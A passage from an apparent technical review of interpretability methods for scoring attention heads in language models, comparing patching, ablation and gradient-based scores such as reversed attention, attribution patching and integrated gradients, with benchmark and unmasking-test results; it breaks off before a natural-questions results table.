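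Dividing by the gap also inflates scores when the gap is small. If corruption changes the output measure by only 0.01, a patch that changes it by 0.05 gets a score of 5 and can dominate the average. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by discarding pairs with a gap below 0.5.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a head is harmful. When Liu and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores, performance gradually declined by amounts that varied between models, and didn't consistently improve. They conclude that a negative score can mean that the head's clean output conflicts with the rest of the corrupted run.

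Scores aren't directly comparable between models either. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every head in three vision-language models, whose language parts have 272, 832 and 1,152 heads. Patching a single head had less effect in the models with more heads.

### Ranking heads by whole answers

Probabilities of single tokens don't capture behaviour that is spread over a long answer, such as writing in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, therefore score whole answers. They collect the model's answer $r$ to a prompt that requests prose and its answer $r'$ to a matching prompt that requests verse. They then run the prose prompt with one head's output taken from the verse prompt and compute

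$$\log p(r' \mid \text{patched}) - \log p(r \mid \text{patched})$$

Unlike the AIE, this formula doesn't subtract an unpatched run. The ranking is unaffected, because the unpatched value is the same for every head.

They used 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviours and tested the rankings by changing the outputs of the top heads to steer the model. In Qwen-14B, one steering method made the model refuse requests with an average success of 0.48 when they chose heads by patching, 0.20 at random and 0.08 by zeroing. But patching was not always the best way to choose heads for steering. With another steering method, zeroing did better than patching on verse (0.36 against 0.28), and in some settings a method that trains a classifier on each head's output did best.

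### What to put in the head's place

Different interventions answer different questions, even when researchers call all of them measures of importance:

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero the head in a clean run | How much does the answer suffer if the head adds nothing? |
| Insert the head's average in a clean run | How much does the answer depend on how the head's output varies between prompts? |
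| Insert its output from a random other prompt | How much does the answer suffer if the head carries another prompt's information? |
| Insert its output from a corrupted prompt in a clean run | Is the head necessary for the answer that distinguishes the two prompts? |
| Insert its clean output in a corrupted run | Is the head's output enough to bring back the right answer? |

Zeroing a head's output is the easiest method to apply because it needs no second prompt, but zero may be a very unusual output for the head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation.

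Suppose one entry of a head's output averages 10 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting it to zero moves it by 20 standard deviations. The later layers were trained with values near 10, so their response to zero may have little to do with what the head contributes to this task. A head with almost no relevant information could therefore get a high importance score.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage: "deletion", the loss of useful information, and "spoofing", the effect of a replacement that gives later layers misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they train a constant replacement to do as little damage as possible. For the median component on the name task in GPT2-small, this replacement caused 11.1% of the loss from zeroing and 33.0% of the loss from inserting the average. By their definition, most of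 the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing.

They also compared each method with patching from a prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeroing, 0.825 for the average, 0.828 for an output from a random other prompt and 0.907 for their trained constant. These figures include feed-forward blocks as well as heads. Zeroing seems to rank the components in a noticeably different order, though patching from another prompt isn't a perfect reference.

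The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average matters less in some cases. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics lowered performance by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the two methods gave similar results. The experiment removed only these few strong heads, and removed them together, so it doesn't show whether the methods would rank all the heads alike.

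*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that a head's average output keeps any information that is constant across the prompts. If every prompt asks for an antonym, the average may contain the instruction to give an antonym. Inserting it into another antonym prompt would leave the instruction in place, and the head would look unimportant even if it carried that instruction. Todd and colleagues use this property by inserting the average into prompts whose examples no longer show the task.

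Even real outputs can create unnatural internal states when a researcher inserts them into a different run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common interventions produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differ from each other. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that interactions between components also distort patching scores, and that the distortion grows with the distance between the original and inserted activations.

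To remove a head, the code has to zero its output before the output projection mixes the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the common mistake of zeroing part of the attention layer's output after the projection instead. In a copying test on a model with 144 heads, the scores from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

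### Restoring or damaging

The direction of patching can change the ranking of heads as much as the choice of replacement does. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring one head at a time misses heads that only work together, while damaging one at a time misses heads that can compensate for each other.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds both patterns in GPT2-small on the name task. Head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, has the largest effect of any head when restored in a corrupted run, but only the twelfth largest when damaged in a clean run. Four backup heads rank between 4 and 12 when restored, and between 15 and 128 when damaged. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 when damaged, but only one does when restored. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so later heads still receive little useful input after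 one of these heads is restored.

A low score in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Using both directions doubles the number of patched runs but can find heads that one direction alone would miss.

### Which output to measure

The AIE measures the change in the right answer's probability. Like a loss based on plain probability, it gives little weight to prompts where the answer is very unlikely.

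Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption lowered the average probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for heads of this kind required a fall of about 0.027. Patching one head known to work against the right name lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the head went undetected.

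The difference between the right and wrong answers' logits, which has no lower limit, made the same head easy to detect. Like a contrastive loss, this measure also cancels the effect of heads that make all names more likely. When there is no obvious wrong answer, the KL divergence can measure how far the whole output distribution moves, but it includes changes unrelated to the answer.

Accuracy is the crudest measure of a single head's importance because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. If zeroing a head lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same even though the head made a large contribution.

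### The two versions Katz and Wolf used

Katz and Wolf tested two versions of causal mediation, CM1 and CM2. CM1 sets each head's output to zero in turn. It measures how much the model depends on a head while all the others still work, and it has the problems of zeroing described above.

If a head's CM1 score is the patched result minus the original result, as in the AIE, zeroing a useful head gives a negative score. The most important heads then have the lowest scores, so heads must be ranked from lowest to highest. The appendix lists results for both orders, and the causal mediation numbers in the main GPT2-xl comparison match those for the reversed CM1 order.

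CM2 replaces each head's output with its average over a few held-out examples instead of with zeros, using the implementation of Todd and colleagues. Katz and Wolf don't mention shuffled answers in their short description, and prompts without solved examples have no answers to shuffle. If they inserted the averages into intact prompts of the same task, CM2 would mainly measure how a head's output varies between questions, whereas the original test measures how much of the task a head can restore.

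They also write that they leave out effects at the last token of the prompt, which they call the target token, whereas Todd and colleagues take their averages at that position. Anyone repeating the comparison should therefore record which prompt receives the patch and at which positions, because the term "causal mediation" doesn't specify either.

### The cost of intervening

Patching each of GPT2-xl's 1,200 heads on 25 prompts takes 30,000 forward passes, plus a few dozen for the unpatched runs and the averages. Reversed attention takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes for all the heads together.

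Comparing the two methods with one ratio requires an assumption about how much compute a backward pass takes. A common estimate is twice that of a forward pass, because each weight matrix needs one multiplication for the gradient of its input and another for its own gradient. Reversed attention then takes as much compute as 75 forward passes, and patching takes 400 times as much. If the software skips the weight gradients, which reversed attention doesn't need, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass and the ratio is closer to 600.

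Both ratios assume that every patched run starts from the beginning. Patching a head in layer 30 doesn't change the outputs of earlier layers, so saving those outputs would cut the work roughly in half on average. If the patch affects only the last token, the saved keys and values of earlier tokens also remain valid. For a prompt of 60 tokens, the 30,000 runs would then need about as much arithmetic as 250 full forward passes, which is only three or four times as much as reversed attention needs. This takes more complicated code, and reusing the keys and values doesn't work when the patch covers every position.

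The ratio depends more on the number of heads than on the size of the model. Llama 2 7B has more than four times as many parameters as GPT2-xl but fewer heads (1,024), so patching it on 25 prompts takes 25,600 passes. The 70B version has 5,120 heads and would need 128,000 passes. Reversed attention needs 25 forward and 25 backward passes for any of these models, although each pass takes longer in a larger model and the backward pass needs extra memory to store intermediate results. Reversed attention saves passes only compared with full patching, since gradient approximations to patching also need just a few passes per prompt.

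## Other gradient scores for heads and how they differ

Reversed attention is one of several ways to score heads with gradients. They all start from the same error signal, so the choice of loss affects every score. But they combine that signal with different quantities and can rank the same heads in opposite orders.

### The mask gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wanted to know how many heads a trained transformer can lose. They attached a multiplier $\xi_h$ to each head's output, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. To score the heads, they differentiated the loss with respect to each multiplier and averaged the size of the derivative over examples:

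$$I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial L^{(n)}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This score has a simple relation to reversed attention. The multiplier scales the head's output $o_i$ at every token, so raising it by a small $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon o_i$ at token $i$ and changes the loss by about $\varepsilon\, e_i \cdot o_i$. Each $e_i \cdot o_i$ is the row mean $m_i$, so adding up the tokens gives

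$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i e_i \cdot o_i = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}E_{ij} = \sum_i m_i$$

For one prompt, the mask gradient is therefore the sum of the row means $m_i$ that Katz and Wolf subtract from $E$ to get $R$. It estimates that removing the head, by moving the multiplier from 1 to 0, changes the loss by $-\sum_i m_i$. Reversed attention instead estimates the effect of redirecting the head's attention.

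Neither score can be computed from the other, because adding a constant to a row of $E$ changes the row mean but not $R$. The first token's row of $R$ is always zero, but the token still adds its row mean $E_{11}$ to the mask gradient.

The mask gradient is also easier to compute. It needs only the head's output and the gradient at that output, so it works with fused attention kernels that never store an attention map.

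Michel and colleagues tested the score by removing heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring. A large English–French translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a text-classification model with 144 heads, could lose about 40%. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

Surprisingly, this order worked better than ordering heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, which is the effect the gradient approximates. One likely reason is that the effect was measured by translation quality or accuracy, which hardly changed when a single head was removed. In the translation model's encoder self-attention, only eight of the 96 heads caused a statistically significant change when removed, and four of those changes were improvements. The order of the other 88 heads was probably mostly noise.

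Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for keeping examples with opposite signs from cancelling, but values within an example can still cancel. A head with a row mean of 0.3 at one token and −0.3 at another scores zero, although it affects the loss at both. The norm of $R$ avoids this problem because it squares each entry before adding.

### Two heads that swap places

The row worked out by hand earlier shows how far the two scores can disagree. Keep $E = (0.5, -2.0, 0.1)$ and compare two heads that differ only in their attention:

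| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
| Row mean | −0.04 | 0.471 |
| $R$ before scaling | (0.378, −0.392, 0.014) | (0.028, −0.025, −0.004) |
| Norm of $R$ before scaling | 0.545 | 0.038 |

Head 2 is almost 12 times as important as head 1 when measured by the size of the mask gradient, but about one-fourteenth as important when measured by the norm of $R$.

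The two rankings differ because one measures the effect of removing a head and the other measures the effect of small changes to its attention scores. Removing head 1 should raise the loss by only 0.04, because the harm it does by copying from token 1 nearly cancels the help it gives by copying from token 2. Shifting a little attention from token 1 to token 2 would reduce the harm and increase the help, so its reversed map is strong. Head 2 copies almost entirely from token 1, which works against the target, so removing it should lower the loss by 0.471. Small changes to its scores would barely change its attention, so its reversed map is faint.

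Head 2's attention is saturated, meaning the softmax is almost flat there. This makes $R$ nearly zero, but not necessarily the row mean. If all of head 2's attention were on token 1, the row mean would equal that token's $E$, which is 0.5 here. If $E$ were −50, the row mean would be −50.

Reversed attention can therefore rank a head that already attends to the right name about as low as an inactive head that attends only to the first token. The mask gradient can usually distinguish the two, because the inactive head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

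### Attribution patching

The mask gradient approximates replacing a head's output with zeros, so it inherits the problem that zero may be a very unusual output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a gradient approximation to activation patching, which takes the replacement from another prompt. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient. If $o_i$ is the head's output on the original prompt and $o'_i$ its output on the other one, patching the head changes the loss by about

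$$\sum_i e_i \cdot (o'_i - o_i)$$

Setting $o'_i$ to zero gives $-\sum_i m_i$, so the mask gradient is attribution patching with the head's output replaced by zeros. One could use the head's average output as the replacement instead, without another backward pass.

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every activation in the model. Patching each of GPT2-xl's heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster.

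On the name task in GPT2-small, Nanda found the approximation good for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights of heads. It was bad for the whole residual stream and for the first feed-forward layer, where a patch changes a large part of the input to later layers. The method can also flag backup heads that exact patching misses. These heads change their behaviour to make up for a missing head, which can hide the effect of a full patch, while the gradient measures only the effect of a small change. Nanda recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses that slower methods can check.

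#### Where reversed attention comes in

One can patch a head's query and leave its keys and values alone, which tests only where the head looks. The gradient of the query is $\sum_j R_{ij}k_j$, so attribution patching gives

$$(q'_i - q_i)\cdot\sum_j R_{ij}k_j = \sum_j R_{ij}\,\big(q'_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_j\big)$$

This is reversed attention multiplied by the change in each query-key product. The estimate therefore fails wherever $R$ is small because of saturation.

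Suppose the other prompt's query makes head 2 swap its first two weights, from $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ to $(0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$. The scaled score of token 1 must fall by 4.585 and that of token 2 must rise by the same amount. Multiplying these changes by $R$ before scaling predicts that the loss will fall by 0.24. But the head now copies from token 2 instead of token 1, so with $E$ held fixed the loss falls by $0.97 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 2.0 = 2.43$, about ten times the estimate.

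Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this happens in practice. They compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the original prompt was about which country Barcelona is in, and the other prompt had Beijing instead. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, including many whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights.

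Their repair, part of a method called AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the new query and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\sum_j E_{ij}\,(A'_{ij} - A_{ij})$$

In effect, the repair replaces $R$ with $E$. In the example it gives the correct value, 2.43, because it computes the weight swap exactly. Repairing keys takes more computation because each key affects the attention of every later token, but Kramár and colleagues found a way to repair all queries and keys with less compute than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, this repair accounted for most of the improvement for attention heads.

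Anyone who has computed a reversed attention ranking can use the same idea, since they already have $A$ and $E$. They also need to choose new attention weights. A second prompt is a natural source of these weights, but reversed attention doesn't need a second prompt.

#### Effects that cancel

The other failure Kramár and colleagues studied affects every score built on the error signal. A component can act on the prediction both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. But if the gradient slightly overstates the indirect effect as −1.0, the estimated total is zero.

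AtP\* handles this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, re-estimates every effect, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct effect of 1.0. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or 48 for GPT2-xl. It helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another, so a ranking built from 25 prompts may gain little from it.

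Kramár and colleagues use exact patching to check the components with the highest gradient estimates. This catches overestimated components but skips important ones with low estimates. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

### Integrated gradients

Another way to handle saturation is to take the gradient at several points between the two prompts and average the results. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, describe this method, called integrated gradients, as a sum over $Z$ steps. With $a$ and $a'$ for an activation on the original and the other prompt, the estimated effect of patching is

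$$(a' - a)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{s=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\Big|_{x^{(s)}}$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is an input $s/Z$ of the way from the other prompt to the original.

Head 2 shows why the average is necessary. The gradient at the start of the swap predicts that the loss will fall by 0.24, and the gradient at the end predicts 0.32. The gradient halfway, where tokens 1 and 2 have equal scores, predicts 5.46. The true fall is 2.43, and none of these predictions is close to it. The average along the whole path equals this value exactly if the scores change steadily and $E$ stays fixed.

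The same method improves the mask gradient's estimate when the model is confident. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.99 and a head contributes 4 to its log-odds. The gradient of the log loss predicts that removing the head will raise the loss by 0.04. Removing it would in fact lower the probability to 0.64 and raise the loss by 0.43. Averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimate of 0.42.

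The usual version mixes the input vectors of the two prompts, but a vector halfway between "Barcelona" and "Beijing" doesn't correspond to any word. A second version mixes the activations inside the model, one layer at a time. With five steps, the usual version needs about five passes per prompt pair, while the second needs 240 in a 48-layer model.

Implementations also differ in which end of the path they include. With a single step, Arora and colleagues' formula takes the gradient at the original prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that one benchmark's code takes it at the other prompt instead. The scores could differ greatly for a head whose attention is saturated on only one of the two prompts.

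Some methods change the backward pass instead. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises the softmax temperature to 2 when computing gradients, which makes the weights more even. Head 2's weights would become $(0.83, 0.08, 0.08)$, and putting these into the formula for $R$ would give a norm of 0.28 before scaling instead of 0.038. The result is no longer the true gradient, but it may be better for predicting large changes.

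### What benchmarks report

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. Each method scores the heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them. The benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. At each size, it keeps the highest-scoring parts and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt. It then measures the share of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong answers that the kept parts reproduce.

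The table shows how far this share is from 1, accumulated over all sizes, so 0 is best. "Node" methods score whole heads and blocks, and "edge" methods score connections. IG stands for integrated gradients, which use mixed inputs for edges.

| Task and model | Random | Node, plain | Node, IG | Edge, plain | Edge, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT2-small | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
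| Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The node columns are the closest to a ranking of heads. Integrated gradients improved the node results in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model, often by about a third. But on science questions in Llama, even the better node method barely beat a random order.

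The benchmark counts a head as including all its outgoing connections, so a list of heads uses up the size limit quickly. Mueller and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the poor node results. The gap between node and edge results therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient ranked the heads in the wrong order.

Exact patching of connections wasn't always the best method either. It did well on names in GPT2-small, with a distance of 0.02, but its distance in Qwen was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for plain attribution patching. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that patching connections one at a time may predict poorly what happens when many change together. Michel and colleagues' removal experiment also suggests that a score can closely approximate the effect of removing single heads and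 still be a poor guide to which set of heads to keep.

By September 2026, a method by Arora and colleagues that learns the whole ranking of components had taken first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It gives every component a trainable score. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ components, replaces the others' activations with those from the counterfactual prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. The first adjustment depends on the same product of activation difference and gradient that attribution patching uses. Later steps compute this product with many components already replaced, so the scores can reflect how components work together.

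On the benchmark's other measure, the area under the curve of the reproduced share, where higher is better, their method averaged 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score far above 1 means the selected parts separate right from wrong answers more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the selection leaves out parts that favour the wrong answer. This makes the measure a poor guide to how faithfully a selection reproduces the model.

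Arora and colleagues compared their learned order with those of weaker gradient methods and found clear disagreement about feed-forward blocks but not about attention heads. Gradient scores that take little compute may therefore be more reliable for heads than the overall benchmark scores suggest. This result covers scores that multiply the activation difference by the gradient, and neither team lists reversed attention among the methods it compared.

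### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Related scores multiply each attention weight by its own gradient to give $A_{ij}E_{ij}$. Nanda calls this attention attribution and describes it as a linear approximation to the effect of setting one attention weight to zero. It needs no second prompt. On the name task, sorting heads by their largest entry recovered many of the important ones, though Nanda notes that it may also pick up heads that only help the model predict that some name comes next.

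These entries add up to the mask gradient, and subtracting each token's share of the row mean gives reversed attention:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,R_{ij} = A_{ij}E_{ij} - A_{ij}m_i$$

For the two example heads, the products are $(0.35, -0.40, 0.01)$ and $(0.49, -0.02, 0.001)$. Head 1 has a slightly larger norm (0.53 against 0.49), but head 2 has a larger maximum absolute entry (0.49 against 0.40). The product doesn't vanish when attention is saturated, so it is a useful second map to plot beside $R$. Like $R$, it is small for a token that the head ignores, even if that token would be useful.

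Many methods for explaining predictions use this product to find important words or image regions. Grad-SAM (2021) multiplies attention by the positive part of its gradient to explain text classifiers. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) applies the same product to a model that controls a robot. It builds on GLIMPSE, an earlier method for vision-language models that also weights heads and layers by importance.

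These methods usually differentiate the output being explained, so a positive gradient $G$ means that more attention would strengthen that output. Keeping only positive products discards the links where more attention would weaken it. If the output is the negative of the loss, $G = -E$, and head 2's strongest link is discarded because it favours the wrong answer.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculate a weight for each head in a layer, using a softmax over the ratio

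$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(G_{ij}A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(G_{ij})}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ratio measures how much of the head's attention goes to links with a positive gradient. It is 0.2 for head 1 and 0.01 for head 2, so it agrees with reversed attention here. But dividing all of a head's gradients by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a head with almost no influence can get a high weight. This does little harm in their method, because each head's map keeps its original size when they combine the maps. It would be a serious flaw in a ranking of heads.

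Their tests hid or kept image regions and measured how the robot's actions changed. The method clearly did better than choosing regions at random, but the tests didn't compare heads, so they only provide evidence about which parts of an image matter.

### Adding attention entropy

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, argue that the mask gradient does not account for how a head distributes its attention. Two heads with very different attention patterns can produce similar outputs and so get similar scores. In BERT, they found that some heads pruned just as accuracy collapsed had attended strongly to words that expressed a reviewer's opinion.

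They therefore combine the mask gradient with attention entropy, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated:

$$\text{HIES}_h = \alpha\,\hat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1 - \hat{H}_h)$$

Here $\hat{I}_h$ is the mask gradient score and $\hat{H}_h$ is the entropy, both rescaled from 0 to 1 across heads. Pruning keeps the heads with high scores. Choi and colleagues report up to 15.2% better model quality than with the mask gradient alone, and up to 2.04 times better stability.

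Some of that gain may come from tuning $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each task and each amount of pruning. Values close to 1 nearly reproduce the mask gradient, so the combined score is unlikely to do much worse than the mask gradient on the data used for tuning. Their theoretical argument is a proof that the two parts of the score have gradients at right angles on average, but it assumes that the centred gradients are uncorrelated and that their averages are at right angles. Together, these assumptions amount to the conclusion.

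The entropy term favours concentrated attention, whereas reversed attention, $R$, shrinks as attention becomes concentrated. Head 1's entropy is 73% of the maximum for three tokens and head 2's is 10%, so head 2 does better on both parts of the combined score. The main danger is attention sinks, where an inactive head puts all its attention on the first token. Such a head has almost zero entropy and gets full credit for concentration, even though removing it would change nothing.

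### The scores side by side

In the table, a prime marks a quantity from the second prompt, and costs are for one prompt or pair of prompts.

| Score | Formula | Intervention it approximates | Cost | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed attention norm | $\lVert R\rVert$ | Slightly changing the query-key products | 1 forward, 1 backward | Heads with nearly all their attention on one token |
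| Mask gradient | $\lvert\sum_i m_i\rvert$ | Setting the head's output to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | Effects that cancel between tokens; prompts where the model is confident |
| Mask gradient with entropy | $\alpha\hat{I}_h + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat{H}_h)$ | No single intervention | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus tuning $\alpha$ | Credits inactive heads that attend to a sink |
| Attention times gradient | $A_{ij}E_{ij}$ | Setting one attention weight to zero | 1 forward, 1 backward | Useful tokens that the head ignores; harmful links, if only positive products count |
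| Attribution patching of the output | $\sum_i e_i\cdot(o'_i - o_i)$ | Inserting the output from another prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | Large changes; direct and indirect effects that cancel |
| Attribution patching of the query | $\sum_j R_{ij}(q'_i\cdot k_j - q_i\cdot k_j)$ | Inserting the query from another prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | Saturated attention |
| AtP\* repair for the query | $\sum_j E_{ij}(A'_{ij} - A_{ij})$ | Inserting the query from another prompt | Less than 2 further forward passes for all queries and keys | Curvature in later layers; cancelling effects, unless one adds GradDrop |
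| Integrated gradients with mixed inputs | $(a'-a)\cdot$ average gradient | Inserting an activation from another prompt | About 5 forward and 5 backward with five steps | Mixed inputs that match no real text; heads that matter only in combination |

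## How reversed attention compares with causal mediation in unmasking tests

Only one experiment directly supports the claim that heads with large reversed maps matter more. In this unmasking test, Katz and Wolf switched off every attention head in a model, switched the heads back on in ranked order, and recorded how quickly the model regained its ability to answer. Across four models and 21 tasks, ranking heads by reversed attention norm usually worked better than ranking them by causal mediation when the prompt had five or ten solved examples. With one example or none, causal mediation usually worked better, except in Llama 2, where causal mediation often did worse than a random order.

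### Restoring heads in ranked order

In 15 of the tasks, the model has to infer the relation from solved examples, as in a list of countries and their capitals that ends with a country whose capital is missing. The other six tasks are natural questions, which state the relation in words, such as "The capital city of Sierra Leone is", which should continue with "Freetown". The models are GPT2-xl, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Prompts for both kinds of task contain zero, one, five or ten solved examples, though the natural questions make sense without any.

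Katz and Wolf set aside a third of each task's examples for testing and gave each method 25 of the remaining examples to rank the heads. With all heads zeroed, the feed-forward blocks still work, but no information can move between tokens, so the model has to predict from the last token alone and almost always fails. Accuracy rises as heads are restored, and each method's score is the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the share restored.

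Here are two made-up rankings of the same heads:

| Heads restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ranking A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.575 |
| Accuracy with ranking B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The area under ranking A's curve is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends: $0.25 \times (0.2 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.575$. The widths add up to 1, so the AUC is an average accuracy over the whole restoration. Both curves end at 0.8 because both restore the same full model, and ranking A has the higher AUC because it reaches that accuracy sooner.

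A model that answers only 30% of questions correctly will usually have a low AUC, however good the ranking is. AUC scores for different rankings are therefore comparable only when the model, task and number of examples are the same.

Katz and Wolf also ran every ranking backwards, restoring the supposedly least important heads first. In this test, a good ranking should score low. Read from right to left, the curve shows the effect of removing the most important heads first from an intact model, so it tests whether the model needs them. On the natural questions with five examples, the backward orders in GPT2-xl averaged 0.07 for both reversed attention and causal mediation, against 0.29 for a random order. Both methods therefore give their top ranks to heads the model needs.

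The backward scores also suggest that the curves may have been measured in steps of 10% of the heads. Many of the scores are exactly 0.05, which is the area under a curve that stays at zero until the last such step and then jumps to 1 ($0.1 \times 0.5$). If the full model's accuracy is 0.4, the curve jumps only to 0.4 and the area is 0.02. Katz and Wolf report that accuracy for Llama 2 on capitalizing words without examples, and the lowest score there is 0.02. The step size is an inference, but if it is right, each step in GPT2-xl restores 120 heads at once, so the test can't distinguish a ranking that needs its top ten heads from one that needs its top hundred.

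### Results on in-context tasks

The table gives AUCs for eight of the 15 in-context tasks in GPT2-xl. "Causal mediation" here means the version that zeroes one head at a time (CM1), which did much better overall than the version based on average outputs (CM2).

| Task | Causal mediation, 1 example | Reversed attention, 1 example | Random, 5 examples | Causal mediation, 5 examples | Reversed attention, 5 examples |
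|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Country to capital | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Choose middle of 3 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Next item | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Capitalize | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Pick the animal | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Present to past tense | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

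With one example, causal mediation is ahead on six of these eight tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. With five examples, reversed attention is ahead on five tasks and trails by 0.03 or less on the other three. With ten examples, this shift toward reversed attention doesn't hold on every task. Causal mediation extends its lead on past tenses (0.77 against 0.69) and retakes the lead on capitals (0.55 against 0.40), while reversed attention stays ahead on sports (0.45 against 0.31).

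On its own, the paper's main table gives too favourable an impression of reversed attention. It shows only six in-context tasks, and reversed attention wins all six with five examples. The appendix covers all 15 tasks, and at the same setting reversed attention loses on five of them for GPT2-xl: capitalizing, past tenses, picking the animal, synonyms and giving a word's last letter in lower case.

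Across all 15 tasks, reversed attention scored higher than causal mediation on at least this many:

| Model | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 14 | 15 |

Without examples, most of these prompts don't specify the task, and many scores are close to zero. In Llama 2, each method won six tasks, and they tied at zero on three. Causal mediation won nearly all the meaningful comparisons in the other three models.

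Counting wins treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.30, but each method has wide leads on some tasks. In GPT-J with ten examples, causal mediation scored 0.82 on past tenses and reversed attention scored 0.69. On capitals, reversed attention scored 0.68 and causal mediation scored 0.33.

### Results on natural questions

The natural questions are the more useful test without examples, because the prompt already states the task. These are the AUCs for GPT2-xl and Llama 2 without examples:

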